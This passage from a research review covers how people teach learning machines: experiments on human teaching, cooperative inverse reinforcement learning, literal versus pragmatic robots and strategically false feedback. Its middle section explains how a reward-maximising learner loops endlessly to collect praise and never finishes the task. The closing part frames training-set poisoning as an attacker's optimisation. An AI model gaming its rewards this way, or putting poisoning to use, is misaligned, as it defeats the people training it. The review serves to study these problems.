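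Even with the instructions, most people made mistakes, often without noticing. Of the 80 who received the method, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 followed it perfectly. The negative examples caused the most trouble, because people had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person show only the two positive faces and the learner then ask about the remaining features one by one. This would take no more examples than the optimal method.

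Another 40 people received looser advice to vary the positive examples and make the negative ones near misses. They taught better than people without advice but worse than people with the full method. Similar advice also helped people teach a program to tell pictures of polar bears from pictures of other animals. The program classified each picture by comparing it with the most similar labeled one. After five pictures, the 20 people with advice were ahead of the 20 without it, although both groups ended close to perfect. Some of those with advice chose a panda as a near miss. A panda looks like a polar bear to a person, but the program compared only colours, and by colour this panda was not a borderline case.

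People may do better when they don't have to decide how many examples to give. Cakmak and Thomaz describe an experiment by Shafto and Goodman in which people used a fixed number of examples to teach a rectangle, and their choices closely matched the most informative ones. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that the experiment compared people's choices with the best possible examples of the same number and type, such as two positive examples, not with the smallest teaching set.

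### Showing a goal and merely reaching it

People make their intentions clearer in demonstrations without any advice. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 people move across a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner who saw their moves could find that goal. For two of the goals, approaching from one direction better distinguished the goal from the others. People showing the goal took that direction in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people only trying to reach it.

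In a second experiment with another 60 people, stepping on an orange, purple or cyan tile either lost the person two points or had no effect, depending on the round. People showing which colours were safe walked over a greater variety of safe tiles and stayed on coloured ones when they could have used white ones, which were always safe. They also walked in loops, returning to earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people only doing the task. These detours carried no penalty, and both groups won about the same number of points.

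Ho and colleagues model a person who shows as someone who thinks about what an observer will infer. The probability of choosing a route is proportional to

(the observer's probability for the true reward after seeing that route)^α,

where a larger α means a more determined teacher. Suppose an observer expects people to cross an orange tile half the time if it is safe, and 10% of the time if it is not. If the observer starts out undecided, seeing someone cross the tile makes it 83% likely to be safe, while seeing them avoid it lowers this to 36%. A teacher who knows that the tile is safe then crosses it 70% of the time if α is 1, and 84% of the time if α is 2.

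A standard inverse reinforcement learning program also inferred the rewards more accurately from people who were showing, even though it assumed that they were only doing the task. It treated every unnecessary step onto an orange tile as more evidence that orange is safe. But the researchers had restricted it to rewards of zero or less for all tiles except the goal. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that walking in circles on orange tiles was itself rewarding. The experiments show that people teach more clearly when they try to. They don't show how far people remain from the optimum, because the researchers didn't compare people's routes with the smallest set of demonstrations.

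### Why a learner can end up circling for praise

People can also teach by reacting to what a learner does. A dog that gets a biscuit might conclude that it did the right thing, or that this is a way to get biscuits. Ho, Cushman and colleagues designed a task in which these two interpretations lead to different behaviour (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019). A cartoon dog on a three-by-three grid has to reach a house two tiles up and two tiles to the right without entering the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

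Suppose the owner praises every step along the path, ignores steps back and gives the dog a biscuit when it enters the house. Let praise be worth 0.5 and a biscuit 1. A learner that interprets the feedback as a message infers the right step for each tile and walks to the house. A standard reinforcement learner instead tries to collect as much reward as possible. On the last tile before the house, it can go in for a reward of 1, which ends the lesson. Or it can step back for nothing, step forward for 0.5, and repeat this indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second option is worth

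0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.37.

The learner therefore goes back and forth on the path and never enters the house. The same happens with any discount factor above about 0.78.

If the owner also scolds the dog for steps back, and a scolding is as bad for the dog as praise is good, the dog no longer gains anything from this loop. But the dog can take three steps along the path, two down through the garden, and one left to where it started. Four of these six steps are correct, including the one out of the garden, and two are wrong, so each round still gives the dog a net reward. To prevent this, the owner has to praise less or punish more until no loop gives a net reward, for instance by rewarding only the arrival at the house.

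Most people don't do this. In the first experiment, 39 people reacted to each of the 24 possible moves on a scale from an electric shock to several treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop, judging by their own answers about which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would accept. One group of 15 on average rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another group of 16 tended to reward any move onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction.

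People praise less as the learner improves, but only slowly. When 41 other people taught a dog that seemed to learn over several days, the six-step loop kept yielding a clear net reward until the dog had done the task perfectly for seven days in a row. Even then, people praised it for the individual steps.

Ho and colleagues then had 180 people teach programs that learned from their feedback. People could teach the whole task to programs that interpreted feedback as a message, but programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path and often failed to enter the house. The participants did not reduce their praise when a program exploited it, and they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead. The reward-maximising programs were able to learn the task, since a simulated teacher that gave a large reward only for reaching the house, and punished wrong moves, could teach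 every type of program. Two further experiments gave similar results, one with programs that never moved at random and one in which the learner appeared as a child.

### Modelling the pupil or following a cue

A teacher who wants to correct a pupil has to work out what the pupil doesn't know. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) examines when people do this and when they rely on simpler heuristics. *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the paper in July 2026, according to the Niv Lab (2026) at Princeton.

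In one task, a pupil travels down a network of roads and collects points at each stop. The pupil knows only some of the roads. The teacher sees all the roads and the pupil's route, and may reveal one road.

Suppose a road leads from the start to stop A, which is worth 5 points, and roads lead from A to B (5 points) and to D (1 point). Another route leads from the start through C (1 point) to D. The pupil goes through C to D, for 2 points. Most likely it doesn't know the road from the start to A, because if it knew that road and one onward from A, it would have taken them. A teacher who looks only for large numbers would reveal the road from A to B, which connects the two most valuable stops, but the pupil can't use that road without knowing how to reach A.

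If the pupil had an even chance of knowing each of the three roads to and from A, its route leaves five equally likely possibilities for which of them it knows. Revealing the road from the start to A raises the pupil's score by 4 points on average, and revealing the road from A to B raises it by 1.6. The researchers score a teacher's choice as a share of the best possible average gain, so revealing the road from A to B gets 1.6/4, or 0.4.

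People's average scores formed two clusters, as one would expect if some reason about what the pupil knows and others follow the points. People who practised on networks where following the points gave the right answer relied on this rule more and did worse when it stopped working. They taught better if they first had to mark three roads that the pupil might not know, and the improvement lasted after the researchers removed this step.

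In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), Harootonian, Ho and colleagues gave the same task to 12 language models. Most scored close to the optimum, as the better human teachers did, and most did worse on the same networks that people found difficult. Reasoning about the pupil's knowledge described most models' choices better than any simple rule. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

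Having the models mark unknown roads first did not reliably improve their teaching, although they marked sensible ones. Having them mark the roads with the most points made several of them teach worse. The good scores also don't prove that the models represent what a pupil knows. Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could instead have learned a complicated rule for turning routes and points into good advice. To tell which is true, they propose testing models on networks where such a rule would fail, or with pupils that choose routes in unfamiliar ways.

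### What labellers believe about the learner

When people compare two trajectories, they usually can't choose which pair they see, but their beliefs about the learner can still affect their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver. But if the car will imitate that driver imperfectly, a person who prefers the short road may teach the car to drive off the cliff.

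They tested the effect of such beliefs with simulated labels on a small grid with cliffs. An agent that always executed its chosen move earned 7.92 points on average when the labeller knew this, but 3.47 when the labeller thought it moved at random half the time. An agent that really did move at random half the time scored −7.36 when the labeller knew this and −8.45 when the labeller assumed perfect control. With 10% random moves, however, labels that assumed perfect control led to a higher score than labels based on the true figure (3.11 compared with 1.47).

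In one experiment, some participants watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, others watched a video of one crashing, and a third group watched neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve the car.

People who saw the crash video preferred cautious driving more than those who saw the good one (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group and only the answers in which they were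 extremely confident.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the current agent's behaviour. They warn that a selection that hides the agent's failures would manipulate the labels. Their videos changed what people believed about the car, but the experiment did not test whether people answer differently once they understand how a program will interpret their preferences.

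### Many teachers and one large model

In all these experiments with people, each person taught alone, and the learners were imaginary or much simpler than a large language model. Dandekar and colleagues trained their agents on simulated labels, not on the participants' answers. These experiments therefore don't measure how well many labellers together teach a large model.

Different ways of teaching could cancel out when someone pools the feedback. If half the people in the dog experiment praised a backward step because the dog stayed on the path, and the other half scolded it because the dog went the wrong way, the average would be neutral, although nobody meant that. Shared habits would not average out. If each of the 31 people who taught the robot about graspable objects had contributed only their first card, the robot would have received 31 examples, none of them near the boundary.

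## When the learner assumes it is being taught

People act differently when they want a learner to understand their goal than when they only want to finish a task, but most of the robots in the earlier sections are literal learners, which treat every demonstration as an attempt to do the task well. A learner that assumes it is being taught can also use the teacher's choice of one demonstration over another as evidence about the goal. Recursive and non-clashing teaching apply the same idea to concepts.

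### One reward, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the person and the robot as two players on the same team. Their game, CIRL for short, is a Markov decision process in which both players act. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ. At the start, chance draws the first state and θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. With a discount factor γ, the best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

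Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ).

The robot should learn to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them. If it sees someone fetch coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. The game gives no reward for teaching or learning in themselves, so the person has a reason to teach only because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

Games in which several players each have private information are extremely hard to solve. Here only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a problem with a single decision maker. They imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ and advises both players. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The coordinator then observes the person's action and updates its belief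 about θ. The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which a single agent plans without seeing the whole state. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| × |Θ| possible states. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

The reduction assumes that the players agree on a joint plan before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan, and leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

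### Why an expert's action can be a poor lesson

In one example, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever θ is below ½ and two paperclips whenever it is above. A robot that expects this and sees two staples can conclude only that θ is below ½. It does best to act on its average estimate, ¼, and make 90 staples. It makes 50 of each only if it sees one of each, which it would take as a sign that θ is exactly ½.

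Now suppose θ is 0.49.

| The person makes | Reward from the person's items | The robot makes | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains about 4.1 from the robot's work. In general, making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so the person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). A robot that knows this still estimates θ at ½ when it sees one of each, so it has no reason to change its behaviour.

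Expert behaviour is therefore not always the best response to a robot that learns from experts. The theorem proves only that there are games where it is not. The expert's choice can also be the best lesson, as it is when θ = 0.1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a larger task, in which a person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time and the robot acts alone from a random position for the second half. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each of which measured closeness to a known point. The simulated teacher chose the walk τ that maximised

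φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward of the walk. In the second, φ(τ) is the walk's feature counts and φ_θ is the counts the robot would expect on average from someone with reward θ. The weight η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to bring φ(τ) closer to φ_θ.

In an experiment with 500 random reward functions, a robot using a standard inverse reinforcement learning method learned from an expert's demonstrations and, separately, from a teacher's. In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the teacher visited both areas with high rewards. Teaching led to lower regret and to more accurate estimates on two other measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three). These statistics show that the advantage was very consistent, but they don't measure its size. The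 simulated teacher also knew which algorithm the robot used.

Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the person would make some mistakes. If the robot assumes the person acts at random, it learns nothing from the walk. If it assumes the person acts perfectly, many rewards explain the same walk equally well, so the teacher cannot use the walk to show which reward is correct.

### Teacher and learner defined by each other

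In the grid experiment only the person adapts, and the robot still assumes that it is watching an expert. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, let both sides adapt. Let h be the hypothesis that the teacher wants to convey and d the data that the teacher shows. Then

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h).

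In the first equation, which has the same form as Ho and colleagues' model of a person who shows a goal, the teacher favours data that make the learner believe h. In the second, the learner applies Bayes' rule to its initial belief P(h), knowing how the teacher chooses data. Each equation depends on the other's result. One way to solve them is to start with a person who isn't teaching and apply the equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

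Suppose a robot is learning whether walking on a lawn is harmless or carries a heavy penalty, and starts with an 80% probability that it is harmless. It watches a person choosing between three equally long routes. A literal person picks at random among the best routes, so all three are equally likely if the grass is harmless. The table shows one round with α = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues use.

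| | Pavement | Edge of the lawn | Middle of the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal person, grass harmless | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Literal person, grass penalised | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Literal robot's belief in "harmless" | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic person, grass harmless | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| Pedagogic person, grass penalised | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pragmatic robot's belief in "harmless" | 47% | 100% | 100% |

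When the person takes the pavement, the literal robot compares 0.8 × ⅓ = 0.267 for "harmless" with 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "penalised", which gives 57% for "harmless". A pedagogic person who knows that the grass is harmless can raise the robot's belief to 100% by walking on the grass, and therefore takes the pavement less often, with probability 0.222 instead of ⅓. The *pragmatic* robot, which expects a pedagogic person, compares 0.8 × 0.222 = 0.178 with 0.2 and concludes, unlike the literal robot, that a penalty is more likely.

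With further rounds, the robot's belief that the grass is harmless after it sees someone walk on the pavement settles at 40%. But the equations have a second solution, in which nobody takes the pavement if the grass is harmless, so seeing someone take it makes the robot certain that the grass carries a penalty. Shafto and colleagues note that there are several solutions in general, and that the starting probabilities determine which one the process reaches.

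Human learners seem to reason this way. In one experiment, Shafto and colleagues had people guess a rectangle from two points. People who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with both positive examples in the corners, while people who had picked the points themselves did not.

### Computing the joint plan

The coordinator's problem is still hard because there are so many rules it could give the person. In a cooking game with two ingredients, each player can add one of them or do nothing. A rule assigns the person an action for each possible recipe, so with three recipes there are 3³ = 27 rules, and 81 combinations with the robot's three actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that searches only the robot's actions. The person knows the recipe,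 so once the robot's planned response to every action is fixed, the person's best action for each recipe follows directly. This cut the time for three recipes from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory and the new one took 0.16 seconds.

The solutions include signals that nobody programmed. Suppose a sandwich takes one meat and two bread, and soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup then adds tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing, since bread would fit both recipes. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. In games with three ingredients, pairs that reasoned this way always made the right dish, while a literal person and a literal robot failed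 up to half the time.

A year earlier, in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had solved a similar game for people who make mistakes. The person in their model chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the team can expect after the action. The robot's interpretation of the action depends on Q, and Q depends on that interpretation, so the method solves for both together, working backwards from the end of the game. The table shows how often the team cooked the correct recipe out of four.

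| Reliability of the person (β) | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| never errs | 71% | 100% |

Fisac and colleagues also point out that the players may have to choose between conventions. If a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, swapping the buttons' meanings would work just as well, provided both players expect it. They suggest that people usually settle on the most obvious convention, which a robot would have to recognise.

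### When the robot is wrong about the person

In each row of that table, the robot's assumption about the person is correct. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when it isn't, and use a choice between grass and pavement much like the one above as their illustration. In the lawn example, suppose each robot simply guesses whichever possibility it considers more likely. The four combinations of person and robot then give these chances of a correct guess:

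| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 73% | 82% |

The literal robot always guesses "harmless", which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot guesses "penalised" whenever the person takes the pavement. But a literal person takes the pavement a third of the time even when the grass is harmless, and the pragmatic robot then guesses wrong.

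Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game where both players share a payoff. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic person and the pragmatic robot, and U the payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The proof only requires the person to do no worse than someone who isn't teaching, so the teaching need not be optimal.

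So reading teaching into ordinary behaviour is worse than overlooking real teaching. The literal robot also has the better worst case, but which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach and how well. In the lawn example, the pragmatic robot gains about 2 percentage points with a pedagogic person and loses about 7 with a literal one, so it is better only if more than three quarters of people teach. If those who teach always walk on the grass when it is harmless, the gain rises to 20 points, and the pragmatic robot is better if more than a quarter of people teach.

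The loss can be large. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, robots cooked the right dish more than 90% of the time with pedagogic partners, but only about 70% with literal partners who made no mistakes and about 40% with literal partners who made mistakes.

### The literal robot did as well even with people who taught

Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on people's real walks across coloured tiles, which Ho and colleagues had recorded. The robot had to guess which of the three colours were safe, so there were eight possible rewards. In the model of a pedagogic person, each step earned its ordinary reward plus a bonus proportional to how much it raised a literal robot's belief in the true reward. The model used the parameters that had best matched people's walks in earlier work.

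As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With the teachers, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly. It did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem must lie in how real people differ from the model.

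Not everyone who tries to teach behaves like the model's teacher. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. They conclude that people also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot is more robust to these.

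A more realistic model of the person doesn't necessarily help the robot infer the reward. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic actions predicted people's walks far better than a model of either alone, but the pragmatic robot guessed no more accurately when it used the mixed model. Milli and Dragan use a small example to explain how a model can predict actions better without improving inference. The robot considers two rewards, A and B, equally likely, and it has nine recorded demonstrations.

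| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by people with reward A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrations by people with reward B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model of the person matches these frequencies exactly. After seeing someone go straight, a robot with this model cannot tell A from B, since people with either reward go straight a third of the time. Another model wrongly assumes that people with reward B go straight two thirds of the time. It predicts behaviour worse, but it leads the robot to favour B two to one, the same ratio as in the three recorded cases. Over all nine demonstrations, the probability of identifying every reward correctly is 1/8 with the first model and 4/27 with the second. (Milli and Dragan mistakenly print a formula that equals 8/81 for the second, which would reverse the result.) The less accurate model does better here only because its error offsets the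 robot's initial assumption that the two rewards are equally likely, when B is twice as common as A in the data.

### What a person cannot tell a literal robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can make it impossible for people to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two are left. One shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the first of the two.

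Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side. Placing the first one there is the only sensible move, but someone who wanted the other shape would do the same half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the first shape was b, its belief after seeing this move is

2b / (1 + b).

For b = 0.2 this is only ⅓, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the first shape would have been impossible. Whenever b is below ⅓, the person has no move that leads to the right result.

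A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have started with the top, because that loses no reward and leaves no doubt about the goal. So it takes a block at the side as a request for the first shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning leads to the best possible joint plan if each goal has its own signalling actions and using them doesn't reduce the reward. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because θ has more possible values than the person has actions, and making one of each slightly reduces the person's reward.

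The proof also requires the person to be sensitive to very small advantages. The person plans as if facing a literal robot that occasionally picks the worse action, because when b is below ⅓, a signal can make a difference only if the robot sometimes makes such errors. As these errors become rarer, the benefit of signalling shrinks, and the person's reliability has to grow exponentially to compensate.

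The reply doesn't overturn Milli and Dragan's ranking, which also holds for the blocks. If b is 0.2 and the person is literal, the literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time and the pragmatic robot 60%. If the person signals, the literal robot is still right 80% of the time, and the pragmatic robot is always right. But a person who notices how the pragmatic robot responds can get it to build either shape from then on, whereas experience doesn't help with the literal robot. The argument for pragmatic robots is therefore stronger where people use the same robot repeatedly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support it with calculations, not experiments on people. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study, which they call very preliminary, and found some signs that people teach a robot they are working with and that a pragmatic robot can use this teaching.

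### Learning more without assuming a teacher

A robot can also get more information out of people who aren't teaching. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) have the robot announce its policy first, which in effect lets it design the person's environment. In their test, the robot decided which doors of a maze to unlock, and a simulated person steered a cart towards three rewards that only the person knew about. After a few rounds with different policies, the robot had much lower regret than a learner that had seen the response to only one. Kleine Büning and colleagues also prove that if the robot can create any environment and the person responds optimally, some environment reveals the reward completely, apart from its scale and an added constant. The robot can't choose that environment in advance because it depends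 on the unknown reward, but it can test any candidate reward in a single round.

Recent work on language models treats the teacher's helpfulness as a matter of degree. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), which evaluates how well these models reason about a teacher's intent, describes a teacher who chooses what to present by weighing two rewards:

τ × (the student's reward) + (1 − τ) × (the teacher's own reward).

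If τ is 1, the teacher cares only about the student, as in Shafto and colleagues' equations. If τ is 0, the lesson serves only the teacher, and a student who assumed the teacher was helping would draw the wrong conclusions. The teacher expects the student to take the lesson literally, as in Milli and Dragan's model.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, so that people become better teachers and the robot needs fewer assumptions about them. Mirenzi and Admoni designed a robot along these lines. It takes every comparison literally and corrects the teacher's picture of what it knows. Participants in their study took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they didn't see. The robot's final estimate of the reward was better when it gave these corrections than when it gave no information or summarised its own beliefs. In the rounds that participants taught, however,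 the corrections reduced regret more than giving no information did, but not measurably more than the summary. The robot also depends on a model of the teacher, because it assumes, when choosing its corrections, that people update their picture of it exactly as it would.

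## Feedback chosen for its effect on the learner and not for its truth

A literal learner takes every answer as an honest report, so a person who knows how it learns can choose answers for their effect. Like any teacher, the person looks for the feedback D that brings the learner's estimate A(D) closest to the target θ\*, and D doesn't have to be true. Requiring honesty restricts the choice of D, so it can't improve the best achievable result. It may worsen that result unless some true feedback already leads the learner to the target.

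To teach a consistent learner the exact target, the teacher must be truthful, because a false example permanently removes the target from the version space. But a learner that produces a single estimate can end up closer to the target after a false example, as the ridge learner did when the teacher exaggerated the label.

### A false answer that gives the best estimate

Suppose a mud step is again 4 times as bad as a gravel step. The robot knows only that this ratio is between 2 and 20, and its estimate is always the midpoint of the ratios still possible. The person can tell it whether 3 gravel steps are better than 1 mud step and whether 10 gravel steps are, and may give one of these answers, both, or neither.

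| What the person says | True? | Ratios that remain | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2 to 20 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 gravel steps are better than 1 mud step | yes | 3 to 20 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 mud step is better than 10 gravel steps | yes | 2 to 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Both of the above | yes | 3 to 10 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 mud step is better than 3 gravel steps | no | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 gravel steps are better than 1 mud step | no | 10 to 20 | 15 | 11 |

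The other combinations either give one of these estimates again or contain answers that contradict each other. The best estimate, 2.5, comes from a false answer, even though that answer rules out the true ratio. One true answer works better than two, because the second moves the midpoint away from 4.

Lying helps here only because the two questions suit this robot badly. If the person could compare 1 mud step with 3 gravel steps and then with 5, two true answers would narrow the possible ratios to the range from 3 to 5, whose midpoint is exactly 4.

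A closer estimate doesn't always improve the robot's behaviour, because the robot chooses wrongly only when the number of gravel steps per mud step lies between its estimate and the true ratio.

| Later choice | Better option | Estimate 2.5 | Estimate 6 | Estimate 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 gravel or 1 mud | gravel | right | right | right |
| 3 gravel or 1 mud | gravel | loses 1 | right | right |
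| 7 gravel or 2 mud | gravel | loses 1 | right | right |
| 5 gravel or 1 mud | mud | right | loses 1 | loses 1 |
| 6 gravel or 1 mud | mud | right | tie, may lose 2 | loses 2 |

The map in the earlier example had three forks, with 2, 3 and 5 gravel steps as the alternatives to 1 mud step. On that map, each of the three estimates leads to one wrong choice and a regret of 1, so the lie doesn't help. If the later choices were spread evenly over all ratios from 2 to 20, the robot would choose wrongly 8% of the time after the lie, compared with 11% for an estimate of 6 and 14% for 6.5.

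After a person lies about a choice, this robot always gets that choice wrong, because it has ruled out every ratio that would lead to the right decision. The lie can therefore help only by improving the robot's other choices.

The lie also helps only if no more feedback follows. Suppose the person later compares 1 mud step with 5 gravel steps. If the two earlier answers were honest, the new answer moves the robot's estimate from 6.5 to exactly 4. After the lie, the new answer adds nothing, and the estimate stays at 2.5. If the person instead follows the lie by saying truthfully that 7 gravel steps are better than 2 mud steps, no ratio fits all the answers.

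### What the person has to know

The lie works only if the person knows the target quite precisely. It gives the closest estimate only for ratios below 4.25, which is halfway between the lie's estimate of 2.5 and the estimate of 6 from the true answer about 10 gravel steps. For a ratio of 4.3, that true answer is better. Honest answers require less precise knowledge because they are the same for every ratio between 3 and 10. If the ratio is really 6 and the person believes it is 4, the lie leaves the robot off by 3.5, while two honest answers leave it off by only 0.5.

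People may not have such precise preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two data sets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's judgements and then uses it to guide an AI system's training. They argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

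A strategic person may not need to know a number, though. Someone who sees the robot walk through too much mud can give whatever answer makes it avoid mud more, then watch what happens. This takes several rounds, and the person has to be able to recognise good behaviour.

The person also has to know the learner's rule. Suppose the robot takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is just as sensible for a ratio. The true answer about 10 gravel steps then gives √(2 × 10), or about 4.47, and the two true answers together give 5.48. The lie gives 2.45, now the worst of the three.

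Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, show that some mistakes about the learner matter much more than others. Their learner gives every hypothesis a starting score and multiplies that score by 1 − η each time an example contradicts the hypothesis. The learning rate η is between 0 and 1, and at 1 a single contradiction rules a hypothesis out. The learner picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its score.

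If the teacher misjudges only the starting scores, the harm is limited. Suppose the teacher aims for an error of at most ε, and each guessed score is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true one. The learner's error is then at most

ε × (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁).

If the guesses are off by up to 20% in either direction and the goal is an error of 5%, the error can't exceed 7.5%. But if the teacher misjudges the learning rate, the learner's expected error on some tasks is at least one half. For example, a teacher who believes that η is 0.9 expects two contradictions to reduce a wrong hypothesis's score to 1% of its original value. If η is really 0.1, the score falls only to 81%, and reaching 1% would take 44 contradictions.

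Devidze and colleagues found that teachers failed mainly because they stopped too early, and suggested that teachers check the learner's actual progress before stopping. All the labels in this model are true. A wrong guess about the learner does more harm when the teacher also gives false feedback, as the example with the logarithmic scale shows.

### If the rule changes

Designers who notice how people answer may change the learner's rule. Suppose people's ratios are spread evenly between 2 and 20, and everyone gives whichever answers bring the midpoint closest to their own ratio. Everyone with a ratio below 4.25 then says that 1 mud step is better than 3 gravel steps. A robot that knows this can interpret the statement as "my ratio is below 4.25" and raise its estimate from 2.5 to 3.125. The false answer is still the best one for the person with a ratio of 4, but it now works as a code,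 of the kind that theorists of teaching try to exclude, and no longer misleads the robot.

Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that makes a similar correction. A teacher wants a ridge learner to reach a slope of 1 and wrongly believes that the learner's λ is 1, so the teacher shows it the label 2 at x = 1. The learner's λ is actually 2, so this label would give a slope of ⅔. If the learner knows about the teacher's mistake, it can work out the intended slope, replace the label with 3 and reach a slope of 1.

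Stored feedback is harder to correct. If someone later uses the same answers to train a robot with the logarithmic rule, the data still contains the lie, and nothing marks it as an answer meant for a different learner. Honest answers may also work badly with the new rule, but they don't rule out the true ratio.

### The same calculation with a hostile target

So far the person has wanted the robot to learn the true ratio. Someone who wants it to avoid mud far more than it should might aim for a ratio of 15, and the table shows that the robot learns exactly that ratio when told that 10 gravel steps are better than 1 mud step. Only the target has changed, since the options and the calculation are the same as before.

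Zhu and colleagues write training-set poisoning in this form. The attacker changes the original data D by some amount δ to minimise

‖A(D + δ) − θ\*‖ + η‖δ‖,

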